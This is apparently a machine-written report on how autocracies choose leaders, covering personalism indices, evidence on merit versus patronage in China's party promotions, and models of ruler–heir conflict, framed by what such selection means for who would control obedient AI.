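# How Autocracies Choose Their Leaders, and What That Means for Control of Aligned AI

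## What is being compared, and what counts as a benign or malign ruler?

An autocracy is a country whose rulers took power, or keep it, by some means other than fair and competitive elections. In some autocracies, a ruling party promotes officials through its ranks to the top post. Others follow a written rule on terms and successors, or pass power down a family, and in many the post goes to whoever wins a fight for it. Political scientists have mostly studied these arrangements to find out how long dictatorships last and how they end, but the same evidence bears on what sort of person ends up in charge.

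AI makes that question more important. In the narrow sense used here, aligned AI reliably does what its controller intends, whether or not the intention is good. Song and Wright point out in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective* (2018) that dictators cannot rule alone. The officers and officials they have so far depended on can stall, leak, refuse orders or join a coup. Aligned AI would do none of this unless its controller wanted it to. As it takes over more of a state's work, more depends on what its controller wants, and therefore on how that person came to power.

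### Sorting autocracies

The political scientist Barbara Geddes proposed one of the most widely used classifications of autocracies in 1999. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), extended it to 280 regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They classify regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. A ruling party has this control in a dominant-party regime, a royal family in a monarchy, the armed forces as an institution in a military regime, and one ruler and a narrow circle around him in a personalist regime. The classification also includes hybrids and a couple of rarer types.

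A regime led by a general is military if fellow officers can restrain him, but probably personalist if he has jailed his rivals and runs the security police himself. Some other datasets count a regime as military whenever the dictator has ever served in the military, which is easier to code but puts both kinds of regime in the same category.

A regime in this scheme is a set of formal or informal rules about who can lead, so it can outlive its leader. Egypt's regime survived when Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat, and Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, succeeded him. In Iran, protesters drove out the Shah in 1979, and clerics replaced both him and the rules about who could lead. Dictatorships survive the fall of the dictator about half the time, and those are the cases in which a party or a rule can affect who leads next.

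The classification gives a regime one label for its whole life. The political scientist Milan Svolik argued that this makes it very hard to say when a party or military dictatorship has turned into a personalist one. He also objected that such categories are "neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive" (quoted in Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, *Personalism in Dictatorships*).

### Scoring personalism by the year

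Later work therefore treats personalism as a matter of degree. Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* (2021), estimated it as something that changes over time within a regime, alongside party dominance and military rule. The resulting personalism index rests on eight questions, which coders answer for each year of a dictatorship:

- Does access to high office depend on personal loyalty to the ruler?
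- Did the ruler create a new support party after taking power?
- Does the ruler control appointments to the party's executive committee?
- Is that committee absent, or a rubber stamp?
- Does the ruler personally control the security apparatus?
- Does the ruler promote loyal officers, or officers from his own group, or force others to retire?
- Has the ruler set up a paramilitary unit, guard or security force loyal to himself?
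- Does the ruler jail or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial?

The index is more than a count of yeses. Wright used a two-parameter item response model, a tool that examiners also use to infer ability from test answers. In its standard form, the chance of a yes on question *j* is

$$P(\text{yes}_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

where θ is the ruler's underlying level of personalism in that year, *b* is the level at which a yes becomes as likely as a no, and *a* is how sharply the question separates more personalist rulers from less personalist ones. The final score runs from 0 to 1.

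Seven of the eight questions concern power and the last concerns violence against officers, so a high score does not mean that a ruler is cruel. A finding that personalist rulers purge more generals would be partly circular, because the score already includes violence against officers, but a finding that they kill more civilians would not be.

North Korea shows why the score is useful. Most datasets classify it as a one-party state, like China and Vietnam. Song and Wright scored all three countries with a ten-question version of the index, which adds whether the ruler came from the previous ruler's family or inner circle and whether he rules by plebiscite. Kim Il-sung, North Korea's first leader, moved against rivals in the army before those in the party. In December 1950, during the Korean War, he dismissed the leading general of a rival faction. By the mid-1950s he controlled the security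 apparatus. He purged the Politburo after rivals tried to unseat him in 1956, and by 1968 the party only approved his decisions. It still ran the country's administration, but it could not stop him from preparing his son to succeed him, which the son did in 1994. Vietnam formally had the same kind of party, but its score never rose above the world average for dictatorships. China's score rose steeply under Mao and fell around the time of his death.

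Since then China has moved back up, though the Geddes data end in 2010, too early to show it. Shirk recounts in *China in Xi's "New Era"* that under Deng Xiaoping the leadership introduced fixed terms, term limits, a retirement age and regular meetings of the three top party bodies: the Central Committee (about 200 full members), the Politburo and its seven-member Standing Committee. Svolik (2012) could still use China as an example of regular, institutionalised leadership change. Xi Jinping then took over the party, and in 2018 China abolished the limit on presidential terms. That year Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright applied the index questions to Xi in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman*. High office already depended on loyalty to Xi, and he largely controlled appointments to the party's executive committee and the security apparatus, but he had no paramilitary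 force of his own. They concluded that he was not yet a personalist dictator.

The case for "not yet" is weaker now. In August 2026 China removed two more generals from the Central Military Commission, leaving only two of its seven members active, one of them Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The charges included disloyalty and forming cliques, as Ruberry reported in *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (2026). Yet the party's institutions still function. In October, 162 full members of the Central Committee met for four days and adopted a resolution on party discipline, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). They also set the next party congress for the second half of 2027, and Loo (2026) notes in *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead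 of 2027 congress* that Xi is widely expected to seek a fourth term. China is still a party regime, but a much more personalist one than in 2012.

Autocracies range from institutionalised to personalist. An institutionalised autocracy is a non-democracy in which a party, junta or written rule limits the ruler and has a real effect on who comes next. In a personalist autocracy, one person controls appointments, the security forces and policy, regardless of the formal rules. Having formal rules doesn't distinguish the two, because nearly every dictator has them. Meng, in *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020), reports that between 1946 and 2008 autocrats had a ruling party 87 percent of the time and a legislature 85 percent.

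Tanzania and Guinea both began independence as one-party states with an assembly and scheduled elections, and Meng's comparison of them shows how little those institutions can constrain a ruler. Tanzania wrote a two-term limit into its constitution and named the vice president as successor if the president dies, and it has had four peaceful handovers. Guinea's founding president, Sekou Touré, accepted no such rules. When he died in 1984, the army seized power and dissolved the party and the assembly. Meng argues that a rule binds a ruler only if it gives someone else enough power and resources to become a rival others can rally around.

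### Four routes and three traits

A succession route is the way a person reaches the top post. There are four to compare:

- **Party promotion.** Officials climb through the ranks of a party, and senior party figures decide who rises. China is the best-documented case.
- **Written rule.** A constitution or a settled norm fixes when the ruler leaves and who may follow, as in Tanzania.
- **Inheritance.** Power passes within a family, in a monarchy or in a nominal republic such as North Korea or Haiti under the Duvaliers.
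- **Victory in a struggle.** Someone wins a coup, a war or a contest inside the elite, often followed by a purge, meaning the removal of members of the elite by dismissal, expulsion, imprisonment or killing. Mobutu in Congo and Trujillo in the Dominican Republic both came in by coup.

Real successions mix these ways of choosing a leader. In Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, a rule limited each president to one six-year term, but he picked his own successor. Struggle is also common. By Meng's count, 44 percent of leadership changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2008 were not peaceful.

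Every route to power has filters, stages at which some candidates drop out, so some traits become more common among those who remain. Three traits recur in the research. Competence is the ability to get things done in office. Loyalty is reliability towards a patron, a party or a family. Ruthlessness is willingness to harm other people to gain or keep power. A party might promote an administrator who delivers economic growth, while a nervous ruler might prefer a deputy who poses no threat.

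Competence, loyalty and ruthlessness are all distinct from benevolence. Competence helps a ruler achieve whatever the ruler wants. Loyalty to a patron is weak evidence of how someone would treat strangers. Ruthlessness is better evidence, since people who will destroy a colleague for a promotion are probably more likely to disregard everyone else. But the connection is loose, because a reformer may have to destroy rivals to end a famine.

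No dataset measures benevolence directly. Researchers can count killings, prisoners or school places, but those numbers depend on a ruler's fears, resources and constraints as well as on what the ruler wanted. To separate these, this report defines rulers by what they would do if they were secure and unconstrained. A malign ruler would still cause or permit great suffering, while a benign ruler would give real weight to other people's welfare.

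The condition "if secure and unconstrained" matters because danger and constraints both affect how rulers behave. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of ousted leaders in personalist dictatorships faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 percent in dominant-party ones. A ruler facing those odds has reasons to repress people even if he doesn't want anyone to suffer. Conversely, a ruler may behave decently only because his colleagues can remove him. The condition also fits the AI case, because a ruler with an obedient AI workforce might come closer to being secure and unconstrained than any previous dictator. But almost nobody has been in that situation, so any judgement about a particular ruler is an inference. The definition is also based on conduct, so a sincere believer who would knowingly starve a province for a cause counts as malign.

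### The arithmetic of filters

Suppose, as a simplification, that every candidate is either malign or benign. Then the effect of a route comes down to one line, which is Bayes' rule written in odds:

$$\text{odds of a malign ruler} = \text{odds in the starting pool} \times \frac{m_1}{b_1} \times \frac{m_2}{b_2} \times \dots$$

Here *m* is the share of malign candidates reaching a given filter who pass it, and *b* is the same share for benign candidates.

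Suppose a pool of 100,000 officials contains 5,000 malign candidates and 95,000 benign ones, so 5 percent are malign and the odds are 1:19. The candidates go through three filters, each of which passes 20 percent of the malign and 10 percent of the benign. The first filter leaves 1,000 malign and 9,500 benign candidates, the second leaves 200 and 950, and the third leaves 40 and 95. The odds are now 8:19, and the chance that a randomly chosen survivor is malign has risen from 5 percent to about 30 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

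The odds depend only on the ratio of the two pass rates, so they would be the same if each filter passed 2 percent of malign candidates and 1 percent of benign ones. Adding a filter that benign candidates pass twice as often as malign ones would cancel one of the three and lower the final figure to about 17 percent.

A filter can also favour malign people without anyone selecting for malice, if it rewards a trait that is more common among them. Suppose 80 percent of malign candidates and 30 percent of benign ones are ruthless, and a power struggle lets through 30 percent of the ruthless and 10 percent of the rest. Then 26 percent of malign candidates and 16 percent of benign ones pass. Ruthless candidates are three times as likely to pass as the rest, but malign candidates are only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as benign ones, because some benign candidates are ruthless and some malign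 ones are not. Evidence that a route to power rewards ruthlessness is therefore weaker evidence that it favours malign people. How much weaker depends on how closely ruthlessness is correlated with malice, which is itself uncertain.

All of this concerns selection effects, in which bad people reach power. Power may also make people behave badly, but the formula leaves out this effect of office. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda show that the average ruler's personalism score rises quickly in the first years and levels off after twenty or so, which suggests that rulers partly become strongmen while in office. But some of the rise comes from the method, because once a ruler has purged officers, Song and Wright code him as having done so for the rest of his tenure. Also, half of all autocratic leaders are gone within about five years, so those still in office after twenty may have been unusual from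 the start.

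## Do party promotion systems pick the most competent officials?

Party promotion usually has more filters than the other routes to the top, and China's version is the easiest to test. The Chinese Communist Party publishes its officials' careers and the government publishes growth figures for each province, so researchers can check whether leaders of fast-growing provinces went on to higher posts. They have disputed the answer since the 1990s. *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao, 2024) describes two main theories. One is that the party after Mao promoted officials who could deliver economic growth. The other is that senior leaders promoted people they already trusted, often at the expense of ability.

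### How the ladder works

China has four main tiers of local government: provinces, cities, counties and townships. Each place has a party secretary, who ranks first, and a head of government, such as a governor or mayor. Officials commonly serve as head of government before becoming party secretary, in the same place or another, and then try to move up a tier. Provincial posts matter most for reaching the top. Since Jiang Zemin became leader in 1989, more than 80 percent of Politburo members have held a provincial post before joining.

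The party committee at each level makes the appointments, and its Organization Department runs the assessments and vets candidates. Until 1984 committees appointed officials two levels down. Since then they have appointed them one level down, so Beijing chooses provincial leaders, provinces choose city leaders, and so on. Su and Tao argue that this makes the system much less centralised than its admirers suggest, since each level judges the one below by its own standards.

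To be eligible for promotion, an official must meet party requirements for minimum time at each level, education, years of party membership, party-school training and health. The rules also require socialist conviction and respect for party principles, which superiors can interpret as they like. After Mao's death the party added mandatory retirement ages and a preference for younger candidates. Together, these rules limit the time officials have to rise. Provincial leaders between 1978 and 2020 averaged almost 60 years old, so an official who was delayed five years at each of the three lower levels would probably have to retire before reaching the provincial level.

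In a yearly assessment, the Organization Department also gathers the official's colleagues and immediate subordinates, who grade him on virtue, ability, diligence, achievement and integrity. Some places, mostly at the lower tiers, add a scorecard. In 2006 the city of Wenzhou gave its county leaders up to 9 points for GDP and its growth, 9 for government revenue, 7 for social stability and 5 for birth control. Economic targets made up 52 of the 100 points. Many scorecards also have "one-vote vetoes", targets that disqualify an official who misses even one, whatever the rest of his score. The graders see a summary of these results, but the party committee one level up decides the final rating, and it doesn't have to follow the points.

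A 2009 regulation on promotions requires at least two candidates for each post. The Organization Department investigates them, mainly for their political qualities, and the higher-level committee decides. Since 2000 the central department has urged local committees to publish the names before confirming them, so that the public can object. Local party congresses and people's congresses then vote, and a few officials lose even though the party controls who stands.

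Assessment results have little to do with promotion. Su and Tao found that no party regulation on promotion has ever required a high score, although since 2019 an official with three "excellent" years in a row might get some preference over equally qualified rivals. In 2018, Cangxi County in Sichuan published the achievements of ten people it planned to promote to leading township posts and mentioned a top merit ranking for only one. Officials in the central Organization Department have admitted that they basically disregarded assessment results when promoting provincial leaders.

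A bad assessment can still end a career, but few officials get one. An official needs two-thirds of the graders to call him excellent or competent before he can be a candidate for promotion, and he may lose his job if more than a third call him incompetent. In Gansu province in 2021, 98.9 percent of 2,038 leading officials got one of the top two ratings. A test that so few fail can't filter out many malign officials. If 5 percent of the Gansu officials were malign, and all of the 22 or so with lower ratings were among them, removing those 22 would reduce the malign share only to 4 percent.

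### Growth or connections?

Economists had good reason to expect Beijing to promote leaders whose provinces grew quickly. Each Chinese province has its own mix of industries and a lot of freedom over economic policy, so Beijing can compare provinces much as a company compares similar regional branches. If one province grows faster than its neighbours, its leader is probably doing something right. In principle, this method, called yardstick competition, lets a dictatorship find able administrators without elections.

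Li and Zhou (2005) tested the idea on provincial secretaries and governors from 1979 to 1995. They compared each leader's career moves with his province's growth, in that year and on average since he took over, and allowed for age, education, time in office and experience in Beijing. Leaders of faster-growing provinces were significantly more likely to move up to the national leadership. Chen, Li and Zhou (2005) extended the data to 2002, judged each leader against his neighbours and his predecessor, and again found that faster growth helped leaders get promoted. When Tao and colleagues (2010) corrected errors in the data, the effect disappeared. Su and Tao were both on that team, so they are not neutral, but other researchers have also failed to find the effect.

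Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, instead measured success by rank in the Central Committee. The party reveals only part of the order, so they used a statistical method for incomplete rankings to estimate where every full and alternate member ranked at each of five party congresses from 1982 to 2002. A member's rank formally depends on the votes he gets at the congress, but top leaders can steer the vote, so his rank measures how much those leaders favour him.

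Shih and colleagues found that officials were not rewarded for economic growth at any of the five congresses. Factional ties to top leaders helped officials advance, as did education and the revenue that a province collected. Collecting revenue is also a form of performance, but one that gives the central government money to spend. They concluded that promotion served the immediate needs of the regime and its leaders.

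The detailed results are more mixed than the conclusion suggests. At the 2002 congress, members with ties to Deng Xiaoping ranked 14 percentile points above the average member, although Deng had been dead for five years. Members from the Communist Youth League, the power base of the incoming leader Hu Jintao, ranked 7 points above average. Ties to the outgoing leader, Jiang, brought no visible advantage. Shih and colleagues attributed this to Jiang over-promoting his household staff, who were far less qualified than the average member. That may be right, but they came up with the explanation after seeing a surprising result, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

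Su and Tao later assembled a record of every provincial secretary and governor from 1978 to 2020. They measured patronage by work ties to the "core" leader of the day (Deng, Jiang, Hu or Xi Jinping). They counted a tie if the official and the leader had overlapped for at least a year in the same organisation and region, at ranks no more than two steps apart, before taking their current posts.

Economic growth made no detectable difference to a provincial leader's chance of promotion. Growth was measured as the gap between the province's growth and the national average, averaged over the leader's tenure. The average chance of promotion was 10.7 percent a year. An increase in growth of one standard deviation, a typical gap between leaders, changed that chance by somewhere between about -1 and +1 percentage points. A work tie with the core leader added 7.5 points.

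An able or charming official might both win a patron and earn promotions, which would make the tie look more useful than it was. Su and Tao therefore ran a second model that compared each official with himself at times when he did and didn't have a tie. When Hu replaced Jiang, for example, some officials gained a tie to the core leader and others lost one, through no action of their own. In this model a tie was worth 17.5 points. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 4 to 31 points, but the direction is clear.

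The same record also shows that growth figures and work ties leave much of what decides promotion unexplained. Officials with a work tie to the core leader made up about 10 percent of the yearly observations and won about 16 percent of the promotions, so about 84 percent went to officials without one. Many of those officials had a tie to someone else on the Politburo Standing Committee, as about a third of all provincial leaders did, but the advantage from such a tie was roughly half as large.

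Political connections could also hurt an official's chances. Experience in the central offices of the Youth League raised those chances by about 7 points under Deng and lowered them by 27 under Jiang. Su and Tao suggest that Deng had built up the League's officials partly to check Jiang, who then sidelined them. Their chances could have fallen this way even if they were just as competent under Jiang as under Deng.

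Other researchers have questioned whether ties help at all. Fisman and colleagues (2020) studied Central Committee members from 1956 to 2017 and found that sharing a home town, university or workplace with a Politburo member cut the chance of joining the Politburo by 5 to 9 percentage points. They argued that earlier studies had confused the benefit of a tie with the benefit of coming from a particular place or institution. Tsinghua University graduates, for example, might rise because they are able, whether or not a Tsinghua graduate is already at the top. Su and Tao reply that the data include Mao's years, when the party campaigned hard against factions. But their own results partly fit the sceptical view, since only shared work with the core leader made a difference, not a shared university or birthplace.

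Results on growth have been just as unstable. Choi (2012) found that growth helped provincial party secretaries win promotion from 1989 to 2009, but a later study by Choi and two colleagues, with nine more years of data, found that it helped nobody. Sheng (2022) found that growth was rewarded only under Jiang, the period in which Su and Tao's estimate came closest to a significant penalty. The true average effect is probably small, because the sign of the estimate depends on how a few dozen careers are coded.

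Nearly all these studies compare leaders within the same province over time, because the chance of promotion differs so much between provinces. Between 1978 and 2020, 68 percent of Shanghai's leaders won promotion, compared with 11 percent in Ningxia, a poor region in the north-west. Comparing within provinces is sensible, but it would miss cases where the party rewarded able officials, or a patron rewarded his friends, by sending them to Shanghai in the first place.

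### Could both matter at once?

To reconcile the two camps, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) proposed that top leaders want able colleagues, but only ones they can trust. Growth would then help officials with connections win promotion and do little for anyone else. Su and Tao treat this as a minority view.

Their model treats the Standing Committee as one person deciding whether to promote a provincial leader. It can't see his ability *a*, only his province's growth *g*, which is ability plus luck. Its best guess about his ability is therefore a weighted average of growth and the ability ā of a typical official:

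$$E(a \mid g) = h\,g + (1-h)\,\bar{a}$$

The weight *h* is high when officials vary a lot in ability, and low when growth is mostly luck. The Standing Committee then values the promotion at

$$W = p\,\big[R + \eta\,E(a \mid g)\big]$$

where *R* is the benefit of being in power, η is how much it cares about ability and *p* is its chance of staying in power if it promotes this person. The *p* stands outside the brackets because an able colleague is no use to leaders who have lost their jobs. The Standing Committee promotes him if *W* beats its best alternative, so an extra point of growth raises his chances in proportion to η × *p* × *h*.

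A tie can change this in three ways. A loyal colleague is less likely to oust his patron, which raises *p*. A patron may also hear more about conditions in the province and so be better at separating skill from luck, which raises *h*. Or he may already know how able his old colleague is, in which case growth tells him little that is new and *h* falls. Growth counts for more among connected officials if

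$$p_{\text{tied}} \times h_{\text{tied}} > p_{\text{untied}} \times h_{\text{untied}}$$

Suppose the Standing Committee has a 90 percent chance of survival after promoting a connected official and a 60 percent chance after promoting a stranger, and that *h* is 0.5 for both. Multiplying each chance by *h* gives 0.45 and 0.30, so growth helps the connected official 1.5 times as much as the stranger. If his patron already knows him well and his *h* is only 0.3, his product is 0.27, so growth helps him slightly less than the stranger. Theory alone can't show which case is real.

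The data covered 966 yearly observations of provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009. For unconnected officials, a one-standard-deviation increase in growth (2.4 percentage points a year) raised the chance of promotion by 0.8 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For officials who had worked with a member of the Standing Committee, the rise was 5.3 points larger, against a base rate of 7 percent. Nearly all of the difference came from the fastest-growing third of cases. Connected officials with weak growth were no more likely to be promoted than anyone else.

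Two further results suggested that loyalty was behind the pattern. The pattern was stronger when the provincial leader was much younger than his patron, and so more likely to be a protégé than a rival. It also did not fade over a leader's time in office. It should have faded if patrons mainly had better information about the local economy, since everyone else could learn more about the leader's ability from each extra year of growth figures. Jia and colleagues also found that, in a small group who led provinces more than once, those with high growth the first time tended to have high growth the second time, so growth probably does measure something about the person.

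This is the most interesting result in the dispute, but it is fragile. Only about 200 of the 966 observations are of connected officials, so the result probably depends on about twenty promotions in that group. A stricter statistical test, suited to a sample of only 31 provinces, put the chance of seeing such a large difference by luck at 5.6 percent. Su and Tao report that no other study has reproduced the result. However, their main model gives growth the same weight for every official, so it could not have detected the pattern. The average effects in the two datasets are compatible, and the disagreement is about connected officials.

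Su and Tao also object on theoretical grounds that able people get better offers from a patron's rivals, so their loyalty is less reliable. They suggest that patrons avoid such people, and point out that 44 percent of connected provincial leaders had a university education, compared with 57 percent of the rest. That gap is absent in the data for 1993 to 2009, when 88 percent of connected leaders and 82 percent of unconnected ones were college graduates. The two studies define connections and education differently, but the contrast suggests that the earlier gap was partly due to the old revolutionaries whom Deng brought back with him, few of whom would have had the chance to go to university.

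If the two factors do work together, the party would be choosing able people from among those its leaders already trust, and an official whom no senior leader trusted would gain little from governing well.

### Lower down the ladder

The evidence that the party promotes competent officials seems stronger at the county level. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) compared provincial, city and county leaders from 1999 to 2007. Good economic performance improved county leaders' chances of promotion, made no clear difference for city leaders and reduced the chances of provincial party secretaries. County leaders rank too far below the leaders in Beijing to threaten them, so it would make sense for the party to choose them for their results and worry about loyalty later.

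Su and Tao doubt this division. A county's party secretary has rivals and needs allies just as national leaders do, and he depends on votes from colleagues and subordinates who may be related to each other by blood or marriage. But the county finding has held up better than most. Wiebe (2024) reproduced the county result of Landry and colleagues. He also re-ran several studies that reported rewards for growth among city leaders. The effect in Chen and Kung (2019) disappeared once he corrected coding errors. Yao and Zhang (2015) reported that growth helped only leaders over 51, and that result disappeared when he dropped two minor control variables.

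If growth affects promotion early in officials' careers, a null result for provincial leaders is easier to understand. These leaders have already passed several rounds of selection and may all be fairly competent. If so, Beijing would learn little about who is best from small differences in growth. But the party first tried formal assessments on county leaders in 1988 and extended them to all tiers only in 1998. Many of the people who led provinces in the decades since then had left their county posts before the assessments began.

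Age limits also affect who gets promoted. Zeng and Wong, in *Time Is Power* (2021), found that city and county leaders whose areas grew faster were more likely to be promoted between 1997 and 2016. They did not account for patronage ties, however, so the result could arise because well-connected officials also ran fast-growing places. In the provincial data used by Jia and colleagues, each extra year of age cut a leader's yearly chance of promotion by 0.9 percentage points, and connected leaders were 3.4 years younger than comparable colleagues when they took up their posts. This suggests that patrons might help clients by getting them into posts earlier, which leaves them more time to be promoted. An equally able official who starts late, or spends a few years out of favour, may reach the age limit first.

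### The case for political meritocracy

Daniel Bell's *The China Model* (2016) defended the Chinese system as a serious alternative to electoral democracy. As Su and Tao summarise his view, systematic reviews of officials' records could be a sounder basis for choosing leaders than the unpredictable judgement of voters. Bell is comparing two systems, so evidence that patronage matters in China does not refute him. China's promotion system makes it very unlikely that someone with no experience of government will end up running the country, which can happen when voters choose. Even Su and Tao accept that the rules on education and step-by-step experience improved the overall quality of officials.

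The evidence undermines the stronger claim that the party identifies the best people and puts them at the top. A system can reliably exclude incompetent officials even if the people running it cannot tell good ones from excellent ones, or do not want to. Defenders of meritocracy cite China's economic growth, which averaged 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2019, as evidence of able leadership, but the assessment system came too late to explain the first two decades of it. In 2006, when the system was well established on paper, Zhejiang and Jiangsu provinces still did not apply it to the leaders of their cities.

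A ruler also has reason to reject such a system, because a binding score would take away his power to choose his own people. Defenders answer that the party had no choice after Mao, because the economy was in ruins and only competent government could save it. Su and Tao think Deng exaggerated the crisis to discredit Mao's loyalists. They cite Eisenman (2018), who found that farm productivity rose in the communes of the 1970s. Even if Deng was sincere, the defenders' argument gives later leaders a reason to favour competence only while they feel the party's survival depends on it.

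### What counts as performance?

Suppose that the party did promote whoever performed best. Whether that favoured benign or malign people would depend on what it asked them to do. Laiwu, a district in the eastern province of Shandong, scored the leaders of its townships out of 1,000 points in 2017. Su and Tao reproduce the full list, and some of the entries are these:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
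| Party work, including ideology, discipline and stability | 230 |
| Construction projects | 100 |
| Attracting business and investment | 100 |
| Government revenue | 80 |
| Reducing poverty | 40 |
| Saving energy and protecting the environment | 40 |
| Dealing with citizens' petitions (part of party work) | 40 |
| Education | 10 |
| Health services | 10 |

Parts of this scoring system reward township leaders for serving the people they govern. Reducing poverty is worth four times as much as health services, and the district could disqualify a leader over deadly fires, food poisoning or pollution. But dealing with petitions is also worth four times as much as health services, and the score alone may not show whether an official reduced complaints by solving problems or by frightening the people who complained.

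Birth control was also on the list of vetoes. An official who was unwilling to press families into having fewer children could fail on that ground alone, however well he did everything else. Benign candidates may therefore pass this filter less often than malign ones. The vetoes on food safety and workplace accidents may have the opposite effect, and nobody has measured the net effect.

Targets also reward officials who are willing to lie. Much of the data on an official's achievements comes from departments he controls, and Su and Tao cite several studies that found systematic falsification of local GDP figures. An honest official then has to compete against invented numbers. This may be one reason higher-level committees ignore the scores.

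The most serious example of this problem predates the scorecards. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) examines officials' career incentives during the famine that accompanied Mao's Great Leap Forward. In a famine, an official who procures more grain for the state leaves less for the people who grew it. If superiors count the grain but not the deaths, the official who looks most effective to them may be doing the most harm. Ability makes this worse because more capable officials collect more grain.

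### What the ladder leaves untested

The standard assessment form from 2009 has a heading for virtue, which covers political steadfastness, following the party's rules for collective decisions, adherence to principles and "moral qualities". The first three concern reliability to the party, or can easily be read that way. The people who grade moral qualities include the official's own subordinates, who may need his help with their next job.

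Peer review could still do some good. An official who is openly vicious to his colleagues risks losing the votes he needs, and a decades-long career probably weeds out people who can't control their tempers. But Su and Tao note that the voting encourages officials to build loyal followings that will protect them. Someone who exposed corruption among his colleagues would have trouble getting two-thirds of them to call him competent. The process most directly tests whether a person can get along with those who have power over his career, and both kinds of candidate can learn to do that.

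Zhao Ziyang's career shows what may happen to a leader who is less interested in such alliances. He had a reputation for ability when he became party leader in the 1980s, and he put fewer of his own followers on the Central Committee than his predecessor Hu Yaobang had. Su and Tao think he may have held back to avoid alarming Deng. When he disagreed with Deng over the Tiananmen protests in 1989, he lost Deng's support and had no large network to protect him. Jiang replaced him and went on to fill the leadership with associates from Shanghai. One case can't establish a pattern, but this one is consistent with the evidence that, near the top, work ties matter more than results.

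Researchers cannot use any of these methods to study the last step, from the national leadership to the top post. About two provincial party secretaries a year move up to national positions, which over four decades is enough for statistics. But only four people have been the party's core leader since Mao, and the party chose none of them by scorecard. The last step also differs because at every earlier stage the official has superiors who can dismiss him, so his record shows how he behaves under supervision. A malign official with enough patience has every reason to behave well until he has no superiors.

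## Do succession rules and term limits decide who takes over?

Party scorecards have never decided who gets the top post. In some autocracies, a constitution or long-standing practice instead fixes when the leader must leave, and sometimes who succeeds him. Such rules should leave less to fight over, although a ruler who names his heir also creates the person best placed to overthrow him, and a ruler strong enough to ignore the rules may prefer to have no heir.

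### The crown-prince problem

Rulers face a dilemma over whether to name an heir, which the political scientist John Herz called the crown-prince problem in 1952. If a ruler names nobody, the officials around him don't know whom to support when he dies. Each has reason to prepare for a fight, and some may move early, while they still have their jobs. Naming an heir removes much of that uncertainty, but it also gives the heir followers, money and experience, which he could use to take power before the ruler is ready to leave.

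Meng, Paine and Powell (2022) argue in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* that whenever a dictator shares power, anyone strong enough to hold him to his promises can often overthrow him too. A weak rule avoids this danger because the ruler can easily cancel it, but for the same reason nobody can rely on it.

Naming an heir can still help protect a ruler from rivals outside the line of succession, according to a model by Konrad and Mui (2017) that Lee (2026) summarises in *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*. In the model, a ruler faces a prince, who is the heir, and a duke. The prince is better placed than the duke to overthrow the ruler, but he also helps to fight off the duke, who therefore has to beat two people instead of one.

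Lee argues in an undergraduate thesis that heirs usually make a ruler less safe. Officials who lose out when the ruler chooses someone else may attack before the heir grows too strong, and the heir may join a plot instead of resisting it. Lee found that autocracies had a formal successor in place only about 21 percent of the time between 1966 and 2023. This is weak evidence that heirs don't protect rulers, because a ruler may go without one if he cares little about what happens after his death. The count also leaves out informal heirs. Kim Jong-il prepared his son to rule North Korea but did not name him publicly until the year before his own death.

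### When ruler and heir turn on each other

*Last step to the throne* (Zhou 2021) models the relationship between a ruler and his heir as a game that repeats until the ruler dies or one of them moves against the other. The heir has power *S*, measured relative to the ruler's on a scale from 0 to 1. In each period he builds up more of it, quickly or slowly. He can then attack, winning with probability *S*. If he doesn't attack, the ruler can dismiss him. If the ruler dies first, the heir takes over with probability *S* + *w*, capped at 1, where *w* is the protection that law or custom gives to the succession. The ruler's chance of dying rises with each period.

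An heir who takes the throne gains *R*, and one who loses his place forfeits *b*. The average value of an attack is therefore

$$S \times R - (1-S) \times b$$

Suppose *R* and *b* are both 10 and the heir has a 20 percent chance of winning if he attacks. An attack is then worth −6. If he waits until the ruler dies and custom adds 50 percentage points to his chances, he has a 70 percent chance of taking over, which is worth +4. An heir who felt secure would therefore wait. But dismissal is worth −10, so an heir who was sure he would be dismissed would attack. Ignoring the time he would spend waiting, he attacks once he puts the chance of dismissal above about 71 percent.

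The ruler can also foresee that a frightened heir might attack, which gives him a reason to dismiss the heir sooner. Zhou mainly argues that the two can end up fighting even if neither is especially greedy. An heir has reason to fear dismissal because, of the 27 crown princes Zhou counts who lost their title in Chinese history since 221 BC, 21 were executed by the monarch who dismissed them or by the next monarch.

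In Zhou's model, the relationship begins with a honeymoon, when the heir is too weak to threaten anyone and gathers power as fast as he can. If the ruler stays healthy, a period of mutual suspicion follows. The heir is now strong enough to worry the ruler but too weak to beat him, so the heir's best strategy is to keep a low profile. If the ruler loses patience anyway, the heir prepares for a fight. The danger fades when the ruler is close to death, because he has few years of power left to protect and more to gain from an orderly handover. If the ruler's health fails quickly, the period of suspicion may never occur.

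Succession rules can make conflict between a ruler and his heir less likely or more likely. An heir whose position is legally protected is less likely to be dismissed, and so has less reason to attack the ruler. In imperial China, a son of the empress had the strongest claim, and such heirs came into conflict with the emperor in 4 of 46 cases (8.7 percent), compared with 20.1 percent for other heirs. But a rule that also fixes who comes next can leave a healthy ruler with a powerful rival from his first day in power. In Saudi Arabia, the throne passed from one son of Ibn Saud to another, so heirs tended to be old and well established. King Salman took the throne in 2015, removed two crown princes within two and a half years and gave the position to his own son.

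An heir's good behaviour while he is under suspicion is poor evidence of what he would do once secure. The same is true of officials who still have superiors.

### What the cross-country studies found

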